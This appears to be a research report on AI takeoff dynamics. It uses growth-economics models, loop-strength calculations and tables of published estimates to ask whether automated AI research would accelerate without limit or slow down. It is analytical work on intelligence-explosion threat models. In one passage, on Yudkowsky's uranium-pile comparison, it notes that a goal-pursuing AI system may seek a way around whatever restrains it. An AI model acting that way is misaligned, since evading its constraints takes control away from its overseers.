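# AI takeoff with low or bounded returns to reinvested AI research

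## Reinvestment returns and the hard takeoff

AI takeoff is the passage of artificial intelligence from about human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is hard if it takes months or less and reinvestment is its main cause. Reinvestment means using current AI systems as labour in the research that produces the next ones, so that each better system does more of the work on its successor. For this loop to run away, each gain in capability has to produce a larger gain on the next turn. That may not happen, either because the return on reinvestment is too low from the start or because it starts high and falls as AI research nears some limit.

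### Good's argument

The case for a runaway loop goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

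Given the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine would be a better designer than any person. The argument's weak step is inferring an explosion from the machine's ability to design a better machine. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

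Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about how large the successive improvements are. According to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), the philosopher David Chalmers named one version of this premise the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents economic models of the feedback loop, singles out the same step in Good's paragraph. It notes that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some other input.

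### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later recast the dispute as a question of how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. These are the gains an AI developer or AI system gets from putting computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into producing cognitive labour, and putting that labour into producing larger, faster or better-designed minds.

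His illustration is the pile of uranium and graphite bricks in which Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first man-made critical chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. While k is below 1, the pile multiplies stray neutrons only by a fixed factor. The team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady value. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later.

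A very small difference in k thus separated a pile that levelled off from one that kept climbing. How fast it climbed depended on the roughly 0.6% of fission neutrons that are released late, as the fission products break down further. Without these, the pile's k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not keep growing until they arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. In AI research, the corresponding quantities are the return on each cycle of reinvestment and the time a cycle takes.

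Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy here, and he names one important difference himself. Uranium bricks do not push the rod back out, whereas an AI system that pursues goals may look for a way around whatever holds it back. The comparison does give him a scale on which to place three views:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most interesting problems demand exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an amount of work w yields a gain of only log(w). Reinvesting that gain gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more: for w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first figure is 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third is the same as the second to three decimals.
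- In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially, and AI joins that process and gradually quickens it. Yudkowsky attributes this view, tentatively, to Hanson.
- In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even for gains that the AI can reinvest at once, such as rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky rests this case largely on human evolution, and it is this scenario that he says people call a hard takeoff.

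### Loop strength

Later work replaces k with quantities that researchers can try to estimate. Software quality, A, is how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of computing hardware yields. Research effort is the effective amount of human and AI research labour that goes into improving A. The return to research effort, r, is the number of times A doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort, the total so far. Doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as good if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

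The return r covers only half of the loop, because better software must also lead to more research. Loop strength is r multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort that a 1% rise in A causes. If loop strength is above 1, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising while compute, human staff and other outside inputs stay fixed. In a hypothetical case where r is 1.2 and a 1% rise in A adds 0.5% to research effort, perhaps because people still do much of the work, loop strength is only 0.6, even though r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same product but split the second factor into the effect of better algorithms on AI capability and the effect of capability on research effort.

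To see why the threshold is 1, suppose that A doubles once, for whatever reason, and that each gain produces a fixed multiple of itself in the next round.

| Each gain buys | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | A after three rounds, first doubling included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times the previous gain | 0.5 doublings | 0.25 | 0.125 | 3.7 times its starting value |
| 1 times the previous gain | 1 doubling | 1 | 1 | 16 times |
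| 1.5 times the previous gain | 1.5 doublings | 2.25 | 3.375 | about 280 times |

The middle row roughly matches Chalmers's thesis. If the rounds take equal time, it gives steady exponential growth, so even strict proportionality puts the loop only at the threshold.

In the standard growth equation, A keeps rising when loop strength is 0.5, and only its percentage growth rate falls. The gains in the table's top row add up to just two doublings, even if continued indefinitely, because the table counts only what each gain contributes to the next. It leaves out the ongoing work of researchers and machines, which keeps adding to cumulative effort.

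Full automation of AI research does not determine whether the loop is above the threshold, although some writers have treated it as sufficient for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define the relevant milestone, "R&D automatability", as the point at which AI can make technological improvements on its own at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. If a laboratory replaced its staff with systems that exactly matched them, progress would at first continue at the same pace, and what happened next would depend on loop strength. Full automation can raise the second factor, since a 1% improvement in A might now add a full 1% to research labour, but it does not make ideas easier to find. If labour were the only input that mattered and r were 0.7, progress at the fully automated laboratory would still slow down. The loop could also pass the threshold while people were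 still doing some of the work. With an r of 1.5, a 1% rise in A would need to add only 0.7% to research effort.

### Low, bounded and gradual

Returns are low when loop strength is below 1. Progress then slows unless compute, staff or data from outside keep growing. These inputs are growing now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. AI may therefore improve rapidly despite low returns for as long as that expansion lasts, and people could easily mistake the effect of more chips for the effect of reinvestment. Low returns do not generally imply Yudkowsky's fizzle, an extreme case in which life goes on mostly as before for centuries.

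Returns are bounded when they fall below the threshold as a limit approaches, though they may exceed it for a while first. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Their example is low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which no AI can improve by more than a factor of two. A limit just above human level would rule out a hard takeoff, but a limit far above it would leave room for one that eventually stops.

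Both possibilities were in print before Good's famous paragraph. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) forecast an "explosive" development, meaning one far faster than any science had yet seen, but he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would translate languages and retrieve information at great speed but never match gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor's note at the end of the essay raises a doubt closer to low returns, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress.

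A gradual takeoff has no sudden jumps, but it can still be fast. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, therefore treats continuity and speed as separate properties. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

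The best-known gradual scenario is the "slow takeoff" that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In the definition that Cunningham reproduces, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Starting from Hanson's 2008 figure of a world economy that doubled about every 15 years, annual growth would rise from about 5% to 19% and then to 100%. This growth is continuous but accelerates steeply, so Christiano's slow takeoff is not a low-return scenario. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely. He disagreed with believers in a fast takeoff mainly about the extent to which weaker AI systems would transform the world before powerful ones arrived.

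Christiano, however, measured the whole economy, where income from AI also pays for more chips, and those chips could cause part of the acceleration. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore does not determine the loop strength of software research alone.

In the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon complains that readers take "slow" to mean a longer wait. A smooth takeoff might well be quicker in calendar time, because developers would be using AI for AI research throughout, not only near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

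### "Recursive self-improvement"

The most common name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, but people use the term in different senses. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, sorted the main ones in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with others. All the senses involve some feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has also used it more loosely. Cunningham's survey quotes him distinguishing that "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup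 in the productivity of AI laboratories.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions. Some systems with these labels revise their own outputs, and others conduct AI research.

These senses of "recursive self-improvement" have quite different implications for a hard takeoff. Feedback of any kind requires only a loop strength above zero, which AI passed long ago. Faster-than-exponential growth without outside help requires a loop strength above 1. Full autonomy is possible with a loop strength above or below 1, so two people can agree that recursive self-improvement has begun and still expect opposite outcomes over the next five years. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and ask instead whether the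 feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Loop strength measures this as a single number, so this report uses it in place of "recursive self-improvement" from here on.

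## Growth paths at different levels of return

Loop strength determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Calculating how long a given gain takes also requires an equation for how fast software quality improves, and most models of AI takeoff use one from growth economics.

### The law of motion

The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many economists were then using models in which a larger number of researchers produced permanently faster growth, and Jones argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted them. With A standing for software quality instead of an economy's technology, his alternative is:

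dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how much A rises per unit of time. On the right, E is research effort at that moment, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each unit of effort is. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more research effort is applied at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2 times as fast if λ is 1, and 1.74 times as fast if λ is 0.8. Economists usually take λ to be 1 or less because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Ord (2026) calls this a "stepping-on-toes effect" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

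The last factor, A^(1−β), covers the influence of past discoveries on new ones. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, offers two images for it. Researchers may stand on the shoulders of their predecessors, so that a larger A makes each of them more productive; this corresponds to a β (beta) below 1. Or they may be fishing in a pond that holds fewer fish after every catch, which corresponds to a β above 1. When β is exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and a given effort adds the same absolute amount to A whatever its level. The percentage growth rate still falls, because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger total. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes this explicit:

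growth rate of A = δ × E^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, constant research effort therefore produces slower growth as A rises. To keep the growth rate steady, effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. Since r = λ/β, this factor equals 2^(1/r), which is about 2.4 when r is 0.8 and about 1.4 when r is 2.

On a steady path, then, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E, a result that Cunningham and colleagues derive as a way of estimating it. A field whose software quality doubles every year while its research effort doubles every nine months has an r of 0.75. (Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as E when E grows exponentially, so this matches the definition of r as doublings of A per doubling of cumulative effort.)

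Jones concluded that although research produces growth, the long-run growth rate depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, such as the growth of the population that supplies the researchers.

### Full automation on fixed hardware

AI could remove that dependence, because better software can itself supply more researchers. When AI systems do all the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed, models usually assume that research effort E is proportional to software quality A, so E = kA, where k is a constant.

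Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two justifications for the proportionality. If A measures how efficiently finished models run, doubling it lets a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently a laboratory trains models, doubling it produces a more capable system rather than more copies, so the justification assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable" and add that it could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

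Ord points out that growth through efficiency alone would be a "labour explosion", in which AI workers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He regards this as a rough lower bound, because developers could also research ways to make AI more intelligent whenever that would bring greater returns.

Substituting kA for E in the law of motion gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

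Here c is the constant δk^λ. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises. A still increases without limit, but more slowly than any exponential. For example, if λ is β − 0.5, A eventually grows with the square of time. If λ equals β, r is 1 and A grows exponentially. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. In this setting, a 1% rise in A increases research effort by exactly 1%, so loop strength equals r.

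### Ten doublings

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Suppose the first doubling of A after full automation takes that long. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. When λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, each doubling takes 1.149 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, take 4.5 × (1 + 1.149 + 1.149² + … + 1.149⁹) months.

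| Assumption | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed research effort, no feedback, β = 1.0 | Twice as long | 192 years | 384 years |
| λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 (r = 0.8) | 15% longer | 16 months | 7.6 years |
| λ = β (r = 1) | The same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r = 1.39) | 24% shorter | 12 days | 18 months |

The top row is artificial, since no laboratory would keep its staff and machines unchanged for centuries, but it gives a baseline for measuring the effect of feedback. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.8 cannot sustain its own pace, but it still shortens the work from 384 years to under eight. The gap between low and high returns also widens as the number of doublings increases. Twenty doublings take 38 years with low returns and 19 months with high returns.

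The ratio r determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly the pace changes. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is again 0.8, but each doubling takes only 7% longer than the last, and all ten doublings take 5.2 years.

The timeline also depends on the starting speed. The example begins at today's pace, but full automation might suddenly increase research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do. With λ at 0.8, even a tenfold jump in effective effort would make progress 6.3 times as fast from the start. The ten doublings in the table's second row would then take 14 months instead of 7.6 years,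 although each would still take 15% longer than the one before.

A constant λ is least reliable for jumps of this kind. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard growth models treat research as parallelizable without limit, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In practice, extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results. If they can't, λ falls as the workforce grows, and a thousandfold jump in effort might achieve little more than a hundredfold one.

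### A tenfold speed-up in about 1.5 years

The last row of the table uses parameters from an illustration of a hard takeoff by Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They average published estimates for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and ask when progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31. A tenfold increase in the growth rate therefore takes log2(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. If this is rounded up to nine, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months and each later one taking 76% as long as the one before, the total is about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

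The calculation assumes full automation, no shortage of compute or data, and a constant r. It omits any initial jump in effort, and including one would make growth faster. But the calculated growth may also be too fast, because the underlying estimates come from a period when compute was increasing rapidly, and some of the gains attributed to research effort may have depended on that increase. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

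A λ of 1.40 is peculiar because it implies that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Steady past growth is evidence only about the ratio of the two exponents, so a lower λ would probably come with a lower β. Keeping the ratio at 1.39 and setting λ to 1 gives a β of 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would put r just below the threshold and remove the acceleration entirely, but past growth gives no reason to hold β at 1.01. The result is therefore fairly robust to the value of λ but much more sensitive to r, for which the published estimates are very uncertain.

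Taken literally, the same equation produces infinitely many doublings within 19 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He thinks the equation may describe part of the path, and notes that a short period could still cover a very large range of capabilities.

### When outside inputs keep growing

Full automation on fixed hardware is far from the present situation, in which laboratories keep buying chips and hiring staff and people still do part of the research. Let X be the research effort that comes from such outside inputs, and suppose that a 1% rise in A adds m% to total effort. The growth rate of E is then the growth rate of X plus m times the growth rate of A. On a steady path A grows r times as fast as E, so:

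growth of A = r × (growth of X + m × growth of A)

The product of r and m is loop strength, s. Collecting the terms that contain the growth of A gives:

growth of A = r × growth of X / (1 − s)

Without feedback, s is zero and A grows at r times the growth rate of X. Feedback below the threshold therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1−s). This equals 1 + s + s² + …, where each term after the first is the contribution of one more turn of the loop. Similarly, a uranium pile with k below 1 multiplies stray neutrons by 1/(1−k).

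The multiplier is 2.5 at a loop strength of 0.6, which is close to what a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies for AI research since early 2025. It rises to 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. If outside inputs alone would double A once a year, a loop strength of 0.6 shortens the doubling time to 4.8 months, and 0.9 shortens it to about five weeks. Small errors in measuring loop strength matter little near zero but a great deal near 1, because the steady rate grows without bound as loop strength approaches 1.

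The multiplier takes effect gradually. Suppose outside inputs triple every year, about the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent research effort, λ is 0.8, and loop strength jumps from zero to 0.9. Under the equation, growth then reaches half its eventual tenfold level after 2.5 years and nine-tenths of it after five. The growth rate rises throughout that period even though the loop never reaches the threshold. Several years of observed acceleration are therefore compatible with low returns.

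Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A small gain in capability boosts later research productivity but also makes further progress harder. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" is the ratio of the boost that survives the whole development process to the increase in difficulty. Gains amplify across development cycles if this ratio exceeds 1. More compute or staff speeds up both effects equally, leaving the ratio unchanged, so AI can progress rapidly even when the ratio is below 1. A system that has just crossed this threshold may look for some time like one making ordinary progress.

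The difference becomes visible when compute and staff stop growing. Progress below the threshold then slows, and it slows more sharply when loop strength is lower. With β at 1, the next ten doublings of A only halve the growth rate if loop strength is 0.9, but they cut it to a sixteenth if loop strength is 0.6 and to about a thousandth if there is no feedback.

### Adding up several loops

So far A has affected research through a single channel. To handle several channels, Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a network of arrows. Each arrow runs from an input to an output and is labeled with an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up.

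In the baseline model, existing algorithms (A) affect the discovery of new ones in two ways. They directly make new algorithms easier or harder to find, with an elasticity of 1−β. They also make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems do more research. Progress accelerates by itself if the contributions from these two effects add up to more than 1. For example, with full automation, a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, the direct effect contributes 0.5 and the effect through capability contributes 0.4, for a total of 0.9.

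Loop strength here means the capability route's contribution divided by β, or 0.8 in this example. The two numbers differ, but they always lie on the same side of 1.

The method has the advantage of not requiring a complete formula for how people, AI systems and chips combine in research. Cunningham and colleagues think the right formula is far from obvious, since it depends on poorly understood differences between human and artificial researchers. The present values of the elasticities are enough to determine whether progress is accelerating now, but a forecast also depends on how they will change.

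The same method can include revenue. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for data and for chips to train models, run experiments and operate AI researchers. In a hypothetical case where the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through revenue add 0.4, the total is 1.1, so growth accelerates even though neither part could sustain acceleration alone. This would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the hardware is also growing, and building chips and data centres would slow the feedback.

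Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed the general theory behind this addition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a mathematical singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds for each loop: about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through producing more chips. These odds are judgements supported by qualitative reasoning, but they illustrate why low returns in software would not rule out a later acceleration of the whole economy.

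Loop strength also depends on whether one counts the research of a single laboratory or of the whole field. Burtsev shows that if laboratories learn from each other's improvements, the field can be above the threshold while every laboratory on its own is below it. A measurement inside one company could therefore miss that the field is above the threshold.

### Returns that change along the way

Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change over time. They think research effort has probably become more responsive to capability, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Loop strength can therefore climb above 1 as AI takes on more of the work, and it can also fall again, which would make the acceleration temporary. If all elasticities were constant, an acceleration would never end once it started.

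In one of their models, a training process has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. The first doubling of the second step's efficiency cuts total compute from 100 to 75. Two more doublings reduce it only to 56, and no improvement to that step can bring it below 50. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second step's efficiency equals that step's share of total compute, which falls from 50% to 33% after one doubling and to 11% after three. A feedback loop that relies on improving the second step weakens in proportion. If its strength starts at 1.5, it falls to 1.0 after one doubling and to 0.33 after three. The acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve the first step as well.

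A limit on A itself has a more lasting effect. Ord gives the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where k is the initial growth rate. Growth looks exponential while A is far below K. The growth rate falls to k/2 when A reaches K/2 and approaches zero as A nears K. A path that starts faster than an exponential can flatten in the same way. Burtsev finds that as a research paradigm nears its limit, the difficulty of further progress rises without bound and his reproduction number drops towards zero, however strong the earlier feedback was. He adds that a major scientific advance could move the limit and start another period of amplification.

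The possible paths therefore depend on loop strength, on whether it lasts, and on the growth of outside inputs.

| Path | Condition | Course of A |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Loop strength below 1, outside inputs fixed | Keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |
| Steady | Loop strength exactly 1, outside inputs fixed | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Amplified by outside inputs | Loop strength s constant and below 1, outside inputs growing at a steady rate | Growth settles at 1/(1−s) times the rate without feedback, and slows if the inputs stop growing |
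| Temporary acceleration | Loop strength above 1 at first, then below 1, outside inputs fixed | Doublings shorten for a while, then lengthen |
| Plateau | A finite limit on A, near which loop strength falls towards zero | Levels off, even if outside inputs keep growing |
| Runaway | Loop strength stays above 1 far beyond human level, outside inputs fixed | Each doubling is shorter than the last until a distant limit intervenes |

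## Diminishing returns to research effort

Which of these paths AI research would follow depends largely on r, which is λ divided by β. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers r by raising β. Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate each other's work, which lowers r by reducing λ.

AI research has already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers cannot make either discovery again, so the next improvement of the same size has to come from somewhere less obvious.

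Duplication wastes effort even when good ideas are plentiful. If two laboratories discover the same training trick in the same month, the field has done the same work twice. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two meta-analyses of economic studies. One found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more research input at once. Duplication can therefore lower r a good deal. With β at 0.5, r is 2 if doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress, but only 1 if it raises the pace by 41% (a λ of 0.5).

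### Computer chips and the wider economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compares the growth of a field's output with the number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper finds that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. Agriculture and drug development show the same pattern.

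These findings show that β is above zero, but r can still be large, so AI research need not fizzle out. Four decades of chip progress at that pace amount to about 20 doublings of density, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings, which gives an r of nearly 5. For the whole economy, if output per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years while research effort doubles every 13, so r is just under 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r is far above the threshold for chips and far below it for the whole economy.

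Neither number applies directly to AI. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and his co-authors measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Part of the high return in chips therefore came from better and more expensive equipment, and r would have been lower if only the number of researchers had grown.

The cases are also selected, since Bloom and his co-authors looked at many fields but reported only those in which they could match the research to its results. They gave up on the falling price of light, for example, because they did not know how to count all the relevant research, which spanned electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Anyone who estimates r for AI faces the same difficulty in counting the relevant research.

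### A worked estimate for language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for language models by dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of research effort, mainly with data on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They use continuous annual growth rates, so a rate of 1.1 means multiplication by e^1.1, or about 3, each year:

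- The efficiency of training grows at 1.1, which is a threefold improvement a year.
- OpenAI's spending on compute grows at 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- OpenAI's staff grows at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.

Combining compute and staff into a single measure of research effort requires a weight for each. To set the weights, Ho and Whitfill assume that OpenAI spends efficiently. If an extra dollar of compute bought more progress than an extra dollar of salary, the company would move money into compute until the difference disappeared. At that point, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the compute share to about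 75%. Ho and Whitfill use 67%.

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The result hardly depends on the compute share, since r is 0.99 with a share of 59% and 0.93 with a share of 75%. Cunningham and colleagues make a rougher calculation, in which software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and get an r of exactly 1.

The measure of software progress matters much more. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of it, and the table below shows each one divided by the same growth in research effort, 1.15.

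| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Pretraining, at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate that does not separate scales | 3-fold | 0.95 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The value of r in the last row is probably too high, because research effort has also been growing faster lately. In a July 2026 announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort had grown tenfold over a year, r would again be 1. But nobody outside the companies knows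 how much of their research spending goes to AI labour, so the correction could be large or small.

The ratio can also underestimate r when effort has only recently begun to grow quickly. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so that r is 1 and A is proportional to cumulative effort. A field spends one unit of effort a year for ten years and then begins doubling its effort annually. Three years later, annual effort has doubled three times, but cumulative effort and A have doubled only once. Dividing the growth rate of A by that of annual effort over those three years gives an r of 0.33. For the fourth year alone the ratio is 0.65, and it approaches 1 after that. Spending on language models surged after 2022, so an estimate from the following three years may be somewhat too low.

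### Published estimates

Other estimates use longer records or different measures of research effort. Erdil and colleagues studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs for logic problems), linear programming (an optimization method) and Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The data on Stockfish are unusually good because its developers have updated it frequently since 2013, and tests of its playing strength show how much less computation each version needs to match an older one.

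For their main estimates, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in three fields of AI by the number of published papers. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, not a year-by-year series, so they used Bayesian inference. This method starts with a range of plausible values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit the observed trend.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares software progress with growth in the number of researchers and estimates that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) later used 1.2 as the central value of r in a model of an intelligence explosion.

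| Source | Field | Data and method | r | Interval | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Stockfish's efficiency over time against research input | 0.83 | Not significantly below 1 | Yes |
| Same | Computer vision | Software efficiency against research input | | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Yes |
| Same | Reinforcement learning | Same | | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Yes |
| Same | SAT solvers | Same | | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | No |
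| Same | Linear programming | Same | | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Average software progress against paper counts, Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Yes |
| Same | Reinforcement learning | Same | At least 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) | Yes |
| Same | Language models | Same | About 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | No |
| Tadepalli | Frontier AI, efficiency gains only | Growth in efficiency against growth in research input | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Yes |
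| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Software progress against growth in researchers | 1 to 4 | A range, with no single central value | At its lower end |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Central value for a model | 1.2 | | |

Most of the intervals include 1. The exceptions are SAT solvers, which are not machine learning systems of the kind that would automate AI research, and language models, the field that matters most here. But the interval for language models starts at only 1.07. It covers the uncertainty in fitting the model but assumes that paper counts are a good measure of effort. If effort grew 10% faster than the number of papers, the whole interval would shift down by about a tenth and its lower end would fall below 1.

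Ho and Whitfill's own figures give reason to doubt that paper counts measure research effort well. Their estimate of r from OpenAI's staff and compute, 0.96, lies outside the interval they get from papers, although both estimates concern language models. The two measures of effort must have grown at very different rates. If r is 1.9 and software efficiency triples every year, research effort grows only 1.8-fold a year, a continuous growth rate roughly half the one they found at OpenAI.

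### Possible biases

Some of the error comes from compute. The compute available to AI researchers grew along with their numbers, so counting only researchers attributes all the progress to them. In the worked example above, dividing 1.1 by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.29, well above the threshold. Including compute reduces it to 0.96. But this is the return when people and compute grow together, and a software intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware. Under Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption about how the inputs combine, labour accounts for a third of research effort, so a 1% rise in labour alone raises effort by only 0.33%. The return to labour alone is then 0.32, a quarter of the staff-only estimate.

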